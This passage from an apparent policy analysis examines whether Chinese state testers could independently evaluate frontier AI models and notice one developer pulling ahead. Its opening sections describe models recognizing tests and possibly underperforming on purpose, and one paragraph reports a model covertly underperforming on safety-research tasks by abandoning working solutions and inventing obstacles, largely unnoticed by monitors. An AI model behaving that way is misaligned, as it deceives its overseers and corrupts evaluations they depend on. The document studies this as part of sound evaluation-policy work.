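A low rate is not necessarily reassuring. The researchers attributed V4 Pro's result to weaker reasoning, because the model often noticed that the situation was fictional but did not consistently act on that knowledge. If they are right, more capable models will tend to be harder to test. All three Chinese developers have since released stronger models.

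These results mainly cast doubt on tests of how a model behaves. They do not show that Kimi K2.6 hid its skill at hacking or science in 60% of tests. But a model that recognizes a test may also do badly on purpose, as TC260 warned in its latest framework, and its low score would then look like a real lack of ability. A developer can catch this more easily than an outsider because it can compare the score with those of earlier versions and with the model's everyday work inside the company. A state tester could do some of these checks if it had the weights, but few with only a test account.

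### Borrowing a model to test a model

State testers also have reason to depend on developers for AI models that can help build and run evaluations. A good evaluation may need thousands of realistic tasks, and AI models can write them, operate the test environments and grade the answers much faster than people can. Z.ai used AI agents to build many of the practice environments for GLM-5.3 because its own staff could not build enough. The best model for this work may come from the company whose model is being tested, or from one of its rivals.

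Using a company's online service for secret tests would be a mistake, because the testers would have to send their questions to the company's servers, where the company could read them. The testers could avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own machines. They would still be using the company's product, but the company could not watch the work, change the model partway through or cut off access.

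Running the model privately does not make it a fair grader. A model may share the mistaken beliefs of another model from the same company, and so accept its wrong answers. If p is the true share of correct answers, m is the share of correct answers the grader wrongly rejects, and f is the share of wrong answers it wrongly accepts, then

measured score = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the same company makes the grader and Model A, and a rival makes Model B. The grader rejects 5% of correct answers from both models, but accepts 25% of A's wrong answers and only 10% of B's.

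| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 40% | 50% |
| Measured score | 53% | 52.5% |

In this example the weaker model scores slightly higher. A government using the results to find the leading developer would choose the wrong one, even though nobody had cheated.

Z.ai's precautions would help state testers avoid some of these errors. For its training tasks, Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution. It counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. State testers could also check graders on answers from each company's models that are known to be right or wrong, which would reveal a bias like the one above.

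OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, describes a less obvious danger, which is that a model may do worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. The company's GPT-6 Astra model did this on matched coding tasks, completing about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior.

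OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so testers cannot assume that every model behaves this way, and there is no public evidence that Chinese models do. But writing a hacking test might raise such doubts. If a model wrote broken tasks without saying so, every model that took the test would look less capable than it was, and the testers might not realize why. They could check for this as OpenAI did, by giving the model equivalent work under different descriptions and comparing the results.

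### Rival and state-backed models as substitutes

A tester could use a rival's model to grade a company's work. This removes the mistakes that the company's own model would share with the work it grades, but the rival's model may be biased against the company. It would be safer to use models from several companies and have people examine the cases where the models disagree. China has an advantage in doing this because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have released strong open-weight models.

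Shanghai AI Laboratory's models are a more obviously neutral choice because the government backs the laboratory. But foreign testers have not ranked them among China's strongest, and a weaker model may be unable to follow a stronger one's work. The laboratory also has an interest in protecting its own products. The line between state and company is even less clear with DeepSeek. Graylin found that it was now partly state-owned, so the state would part-own one of the companies it needed to compare.

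The best way to reduce dependence on any grader is to choose tasks that a simple program can score, as in the software test PortBench. This works well for coding, mathematics and much of hacking. It works less well for judging a plan to make a dangerous pathogen, for which the state would still need human experts.

### Could the state do without the developers?

The government could make state testing more independent in four main ways: demand a model's weights, borrow engineers from the companies, hire rival companies as testers, or build a permanent assessment center. The table compares each option against the five requirements for independence.

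| Remedy | Access | Unseen tests | Elicitation | Computing power and tools | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand the weights | Strong, if the company hands over its best model | Possible | Weak without expert staff | The state must supply them | Exists for public services; unclear for internal models |
| Borrow engineers | No change | At risk when engineers return to their companies | Strong | No change | No change |
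| Hire rivals | Still requires the developer to share its model | Rivals would see the questions | Strong | Good, but rivals may control the machines | No change |
| Build a center | Depends on its legal powers | Strong | Would improve with practice | Depends on its budget | Depends on its legal powers |

Demanding the weights would improve the state's assessments the most. The law already requires providers of public AI services to give technical support during an inspection, but that duty does not clearly cover internal models. The government also has a lot of informal influence. According to Graylin, its 2026 talks with companies about limiting foreign access to their best models included unreleased ones. Officials who can discuss an unreleased model with its developer could also ask to test it.

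Besides the weights, testers would need the software that runs the model, the tools the company normally gives it, and advice on its settings. A second copy of the weights would also be another target for thieves. The state could reduce that risk by testing on the company's premises, but the company would then control the machines and could watch the tests.

Engineers borrowed from AI developers would bring the skill that state testers are most likely to lack, but also loyalty to their employers. An engineer from Alibaba might go easy on Alibaba's model, or take the test questions back to the company afterward. Barring engineers from testing their own employer's models would deal with the favoritism, though it would waste their knowledge of those models. Long postings and a rule against returning immediately would reduce the risk of leaks, but might deter the best candidates.

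Rival companies have the skill and a motive to look hard for dangerous abilities in a competitor's model. They might also exaggerate the danger to delay its release, or copy what they learned. Some evidence suggests that rivals can report each other's results fairly. Z.ai's launch material gave Kimi K3 a score of 32.2% on ExploitBench, and the joint British and American assessment had found 32%. But Z.ai may have reused a published figure, and anyone could have exposed a false score by rerunning the public benchmark. Outsiders could not check a secret test of an unreleased model this way, so the state would need at least two rivals to test it separately.

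Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, favor a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center. AI Safety in China reports that they want it to unify the process, methods and standards for assessing open models. They suggest three levels of risk, based on how capable a model is and how widely it could spread. The highest would cover very capable models that could pose serious threats if malicious people obtained them. They do not think open-source models urgently need regulation now, but warn that a jump in capability could quickly change this.

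A permanent center could keep its tests secret, repeat them on each new model and build its own staff. But the scholars designed theirs for open-source models, which the state can already download after release. The center would add much more if it could examine models before release, and more still if it covered models that companies never intend to release. It would also need strict rules to keep participating companies from influencing their own models' grades.

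A combination of these would work better than any one alone. A center with the power to demand model weights could employ engineers on long postings and use rival companies only to check disputed results. It would need enough chips to run several of the largest models and give them repeated attempts at hard tasks. The Chinese state has the means to do all of this, and it already has capable testers and considerable power over the companies.

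The center would still have to know which model to ask for. Inspectors could check records of computing power and ask what each large training run had produced, which would make it hard to hide a new model the size of M4. They could more easily miss a model like GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made by training GLM-5.2 further.

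## Would the leadership learn that one firm had pulled ahead?

China's leaders would probably hear within weeks if a company released a model clearly better than its rivals'. They could easily miss a lead that existed only inside a company, or hear of it after a rival had caught up. To find out in time, they need some evidence of the lead, an official body that interprets that evidence correctly, and enough trust in that body to act on its findings.

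DeepSeek is the best test so far. There were public signs of its promise well over a year before January 2025, and the premier met its founder on the day the company released its R1 model. The leadership still seems to have been surprised by how good the company was.

### The signals of a lead

Officials can read public rankings for free and check them by downloading open weights and running their own tests. Rankings and tests cover only what a company has released. A company's public profile is an even weaker guide to its capabilities. Samm Sacks, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, found Moonshot's booth relatively bare at the World AI Conference in July 2026, although the company's new Kimi K3 model had just alarmed policymakers in Washington.

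Purchases of computing power can give an earlier warning. In 2023, High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, owned a supercomputer with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an article by the Chinese business publication Waves, argued that, judged on computing power alone, High-Flyer could have trained a model like ChatGPT before China's big technology companies. But chips show only what a company could attempt, not whether it succeeded. The chips may also be outside China. Graylin and colleagues heard that Chinese companies still trained their best models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad.

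Electricity use is a weaker sign. DeepSeek claimed to have trained its V3 model on just over 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw about 1.4 megawatts, or perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment. A large data center can draw more than 100 megawatts, so an official watching the power grid probably would not have noticed the training run.

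Hiring would not have revealed DeepSeek's progress either. ChinaTalk reported that the company preferred "young and high-potential" people with no more than five years of work experience, and other Chinese AI companies hired similarly. An official who tracked the movements of famous researchers would have missed most of DeepSeek's staff.

Revenue mainly measures price and popularity. Graylin and colleagues found that DeepSeek had no conventional business model and that a growing share of Chinese AI companies' income came from abroad. Market value can mislead too, because a company worth nearly twice as much as another does not necessarily have models that are nearly twice as good. The South China Morning Post reported that in June 2026 investors valued DeepSeek at a little over $50 billion, while Z.ai was worth $95 billion.

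Rivals are well placed to judge a competitor, because they understand the technology and recruit from each other. But they are most likely to complain when they lose customers or staff, and a model that its developer never sells takes no customers from them. They also have an interest in playing down a competitor's success.

The remaining source is people inside the company. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party branch in any workplace with at least three party members, so the large AI developers should have them. A branch might hear about an impressive internal model, but its secretary may not be an engineer and may be loyal to the company. The security services could also recruit employees as informants. It is unknown whether party branches or informants report on what models can do. An insider would normally know only one company's models, so the state would need good sources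 at several companies to tell which was ahead.

Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has another channel. Since 2019 it has assigned senior local officials and heads of industry associations to particular supply chains, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons*. These "chain leaders" hear a lot from local companies, but their job is to advocate for the industry, so they have little incentive to be skeptical.

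### Who noticed DeepSeek, and when

Officials, journalists and foreign competitors all had some knowledge of DeepSeek or its parent before R1:

- In 2020 the science ministry named a High-Flyer company a national "high-tech enterprise". It did so again in 2023, when DeepSeek's Beijing company also became one of thirty main drafters of a national data security standard.
- By 2021 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of both companies, was buying thousands of Nvidia chips, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.
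- In January 2022 High-Flyer publicly denied that its trading had caused a fall in Chinese shares. Jiang, Cao and colleagues describe mounting regulatory pressure on the fund that year, so financial officials knew Liang, but as a trader.
- In May 2024 Clark (2024), in *Import AI 372*, called DeepSeek-V2 "surprisingly powerful". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that it narrowly beat a leading open model from Meta on a mathematics test, by 43.6% to 42.2%.
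- In December 2024 OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek was only about six months behind it in research, according to Geopolitechs. DeepSeek released V3 late that month.
- At the end of 2024 Premier Li Qiang visited a technology corridor and a state laboratory in Hangzhou, the city where DeepSeek has its headquarters.

Clark needed only public material to notice DeepSeek eight months before R1. Chinese officials could have done the same.

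DeepSeek released R1 at around noon on January 20, 2025, and Liang then went to the leadership compound in Beijing for a symposium with Li. The organizers must have invited him before the public saw R1. They may have known it was coming, since DeepSeek had shown a preview in November, but there is no public evidence that anyone in government had tested the finished model.

Li held the symposium to collect opinions on the draft of the government's annual work report, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025). Liang was one of nine speakers, Business Recorder reported, and the others included a bank executive, a champion gymnast and the deputy director of a hospital. He was the only one from a company that built large language models, so whoever chose the speakers had picked DeepSeek over Alibaba, ByteDance and several better-known start-ups.

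Nobody has publicly explained the choice. The most likely reason is V3, which had come out less than four weeks earlier and drawn attention for its low cost. Li's trip to Hangzhou may have helped, as may Liang's having attended Zhejiang University, whose party secretary also spoke at the symposium.

Invitations to Li's symposium don't necessarily go to the firm with the best model. MiniMax's Yan Junjie was the next founder of a large-model company to attend, in January 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*. Two months earlier, CAISI had judged a Moonshot model the most capable in China at its release. Li's office may have cared more about MiniMax's 212 million users or wanted a different guest.

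### Did the state miss it?

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism*, written that same month, said DeepSeek had "flown under the radar domestically" until the premier's meeting. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes China's leaders as "seemingly surprised by their developers' success".

The timing of the state's controls suggests that the leadership did not realize DeepSeek was near the world frontier until R1 came out. After the release, officials in Zhejiang reportedly began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders, and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly surrendered their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. If the leadership had already believed that DeepSeek was near the frontier, it would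 have had good reason to take these steps sooner. It might also have asked the company to reconsider releasing R1's weights publicly.

High-Flyer's high-tech status is weak evidence that the state backed DeepSeek from early on. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) argues that the status, which brings tax breaks and subsidies, suggests support from the highest level of government. But according to Jamestown Foundation's figures, 8,463 companies received it in Zhejiang alone in 2020 and 13,191 in 2023, too many for officials to have watched each one closely.

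Local support was similarly broad. The Diplomat (2025) credits local governments, rather than Beijing, with the cheap land, tax incentives and recruitment policies that helped companies like DeepSeek grow. But DeepSeek shared its district with tens of thousands of other start-ups. Officials were betting that some company would do well, and they didn't need to know which.

Foreigners also had difficulty predicting which Chinese company would produce strong AI, which is much harder than expecting that one would. DeepSeek surprised investors, but according to Fortune (2025), it surprised few longtime observers of China's economy, because Chinese companies had already caught up in solar panels, electric cars and many other industries.

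It seems most plausible that officials noticed DeepSeek in good time, by late 2024, but didn't know how capable it was. The one weakness in the evidence for surprise is that leaders may have been startled more by the reaction in the United States than by the model. Even so, leaders with a reliable measurement of V3 and R1 should have been able to predict some of that reaction.

DeepSeek may also have preferred to limit its contact with officials. In February 2025 Zhejiang's party secretary met local technology companies, including Alibaba Cloud and the robot maker Unitree, but DeepSeek was absent. The research firm Trivium China (2025) suspected that DeepSeek had turned down the invitation. If DeepSeek can decline a meeting with the most powerful official in its province, it can probably also avoid describing its next model to him.

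### What state investors can see

State funders invested in DeepSeek much later. According to The Information, the company closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, nearly 17 months after R1. The delay is weak evidence that state funders had failed to notice DeepSeek, because Liang had refused outside money for years.

Liang was the largest backer of the round, with about 20 billion of more than 50 billion yuan, although early reports had a state chip fund leading it. The other investors had to invest through a partnership that he manages, without voting rights. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the state-backed AI investment fund was the one exception, investing directly and keeping its voting rights.

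The fund may now learn about DeepSeek's budgets and plans, and perhaps about models in development. An investor with stakes in several rival companies could compare them. Fortune (2026) reports that government-linked investors went from fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 to more than 140. However, investors normally rely on a company's own account of its technology. Graylin and colleagues found that companies planning to expand abroad often resisted state ownership because it can put off foreign customers.

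### Withheld weights and internal models

In August 2026 DeepSeek offered a new version of V4 Pro only through its online service. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, could find no obvious announcement and could not confirm whether DeepSeek would release the weights, though he thought it likely. Z.ai had also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 that month, and MiniMax later withheld some of M4's abilities from the public.

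The table compares what officials could learn from each signal without the developer's cooperation.

| Signal | Open-weight model | Closed model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rankings | Scores that others can repeat | Scores from the developer's service | Nothing |
| The weights | Almost everything, with good testers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Computing power | A large training run, if it is in China | The same | The same, but not what it produced |
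| Revenue | Some idea of popularity | A better idea of popularity | Nothing directly |
| Rivals' opinions | Informed judgments | Informed judgments | Mostly rumor |
| Insiders | Little that tests would miss | Plans and safeguards | Perhaps the only direct evidence |

The missing information may also matter more if a company uses a strong internal model to write code and run experiments. Its next model may then arrive sooner, and its lead may grow while its public models look ordinary. Outsiders might eventually see faster releases, but those could also come from more chips or better staff.

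### The 2026 talks about unreleased models

In June and early July 2026, Chinese officials discussed unreleased models directly with the companies building them. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and officials from the NDRC, the economic planning agency, also attended. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times that relied on three unnamed sources.

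Officials mainly discussed whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. One source said they also talked about making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offense under national security law, and about limiting who could fund AI start-ups. They had not settled the scope of the restrictions, which might apply only to future models.

The talks are the best public evidence that senior officials know to ask about models before release, but they don't show that anyone tested one. Officials can discuss export rules for "the most advanced models" without knowing how good each company's models are.

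The companies also had a reason to be modest. A developer that described its next model as the best in China might lose the right to sell it abroad, where much of its growth was coming from. The same developer would have a strong reason to boast in a meeting about subsidies.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax took part. Moonshot was about to release Kimi K3, so if it was absent, officials were discussing the country's best unreleased models without the developer of one of the most important.

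Later in July, leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their weights. He and his colleagues suggest that the leaders may not have known about the plans, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the restrictions may have been narrower than a general move to closed models. If the leaders did not know, the ministry may have spoken to too few people to be fully informed.

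### How old would the picture be?

Even a competent test gives leaders an old picture if it starts late. Suppose a company finishes a model and uses it internally for a months before release. The state's testers then wait w months for their next round and spend t months on the tests. When the results come out, they describe what the company could do

a + w + t

months earlier. As an illustration, suppose that a is four months, w is anywhere from zero to six, and t is two. The picture would then be six to twelve months old. These are assumptions, since Chinese companies do not say how long they use their models before releasing them. A wait of up to six months would fit a tester that holds two rounds a year. CAICT, for example, scheduled its first round of 2026 for June and July.

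| Assumption | Internal use (months) | Wait (months) | Testing (months) | Age of the picture (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic illustration | 4 | 0–6 | 2 | 6–12 |
| Only one test round a year | 4 | 0–12 | 2 | 6–14 if the company releases within eight months of the next round; up to 18 otherwise |
| Company releases quickly | 1 | 0–6 | 2 | 3–9 |
| Company holds the model back longer | 8 | 0–6 | 2 | 10–16 |
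| Testers start at release and work as fast as CAISI did on GLM-5.2 | 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Testers get the model as soon as the company finishes it | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Testers who start on release day and finish in three weeks would more than halve the longest delay in the basic illustration. To cut the delay below four months, they would need access to the model before its release. If the company never releases the model, the delay continues indefinitely.

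The leadership cares whether the lead still exists when the results arrive. Suppose rivals catch up eight months after the company finishes its model. In the basic illustration, the results arrive in time only if the wait is under two months. If the release is equally likely to fall at any point in a six-month cycle, the chance of this is one in three. If rivals catch up within six months, the chance is zero.

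Leads among released models can be much shorter than that. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at hacking in July 2026, but by September CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A two-month Chinese test round that began in July could have named Moonshot the leader just as Z.ai overtook it.

### From the testers to the top

Results also have to reach someone who can use them. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" between the people who understand model testing and the people with power, and this gap is partly a communication problem. Asia Society sees the key question as which officials can make frontier AI understandable to Xi Jinping and influence his view of it.

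Several bodies might hold part of the answer, and they report to different leaders.

| Body | What it might know | Senior leader above it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet regulator (CAC) | Which services companies want to launch | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |
| Industry ministry and CAICT | How named models did in safety tests | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing |
| Science ministry | Where research is heading | Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang |
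| NDRC | Computing projects and investment | Ding formally; Vice Premier He Lifeng through personal ties |
| PLA and its technology scouts | Models useful to the military | Xi, who chairs the Central Military Commission |

The CAC probably has the fastest route to the leadership. It is the office of a party commission that Cai runs, and Asia Society expects its warnings about AI to move quickly toward the top. But most of its experience is in political content. Shanghai AI Laboratory has more of the skill needed to assess AI, but no publicly known channel to Xi that is as direct. A correct finding by the lab might have to pass through a ministry whose staff could not check it.

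This division is partly deliberate. According to Asia Society, Xi has divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders instead of giving it to one chain of command, and the agencies check one another's authority. That makes it harder for one agency to mislead him, since another may contradict it. But he could also receive conflicting reports, with nobody below him responsible for reconciling them.

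The NDRC is supposed to do some of that work. After ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Sheehan notes that the government never announced this role and that it is unclear how, or how well, the coordination works. Singer and Sheehan describe the NDRC's rise as a challenge to the CAC's dominance, so the CAC may not be eager to help it.

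Parts of the bureaucracy had already competed for control of the safety institute that became CnAISDA. A ministry that discovers one firm's capability lead could use that knowledge in such contests. It might report the lead quickly to the leadership to prove its worth, or withhold the details so that rivals cannot take over the issue.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

Local officials have good reason to exaggerate how advanced their AI firms are. Their superiors judge them on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, according to Graylin and colleagues, and a successful local AI firm helps with at least three of these. After DeepSeek's success, officials across China wanted a similar firm in their own area. The Diplomat reported that the party chief of Guangdong mentioned industrial policy and related terms 79 times in one speech. If a dozen cities each claim to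 have the next DeepSeek, Beijing will find it harder to tell which firm has actually pulled ahead.

Companies can gain from exaggeration too, because a reputation as a national champion attracts money, computing power and political protection. But DeepSeek's experience gives them reasons to hide a breakthrough. Its success brought closer control of its investors and restrictions on its employees' travel. Companies reportedly resisted sharing another valuable asset with the state when the National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, tried to make an inventory of their data.

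The leadership's own beliefs can also distort its judgment. According to Singer and Sheehan, many in the party thought in 2020–2022 that China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, and had perhaps overtaken it. They had real evidence, since Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, but ChatGPT showed in November 2022 that this was the wrong technology to judge by. A leadership that could misjudge the whole country's position could also misjudge which company was ahead, particularly if that company was an obscure start-up rather than the official favorite.

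### When a rough idea is enough

The leadership often doesn't need a precise ranking to act. During its campaign against big technology companies from 2020 to 2022, the government stopped Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after its American listing. It also wiped out much of the private tutoring industry. Officials could see that these businesses were large and influential without measuring their algorithms.

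The response to DeepSeek followed the same pattern. Four weeks after R1's release, Liang attended a symposium with Xi, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the controls on DeepSeek's staff and investors soon followed. Headlines, downloads and a fall in American share prices were enough to prompt this response, and no public evidence suggests that the government waited for a capability evaluation.

Rough signals are enough when a mistake would do little harm, as when the premier invites the founder of the second-best company instead of the best. The state can also treat the top five or six developers alike, for example by limiting travel for all their leading researchers, so that it does not have to choose between them. Because it has so much informal power over companies, it can often act before it knows the details.

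They work badly when the state has to single out one model or act before release. To delay only the most dangerous model, officials would have to know which one it was. If they delayed every strong model, they would slow the industry they were trying to promote. Acting after an open-weight release would not help. The companies in the earlier crackdown were also easy to notice because they had hundreds of millions of users between them, whereas an internal model may be known only to a few hundred employees.

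Xi appears to want earlier notice. In his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference, he called for risk monitoring and an early warning system. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina, expects this to lead to more capability testing before release. Such tests could remove most of the delay for models that companies intend to release, but not for those they keep internal.
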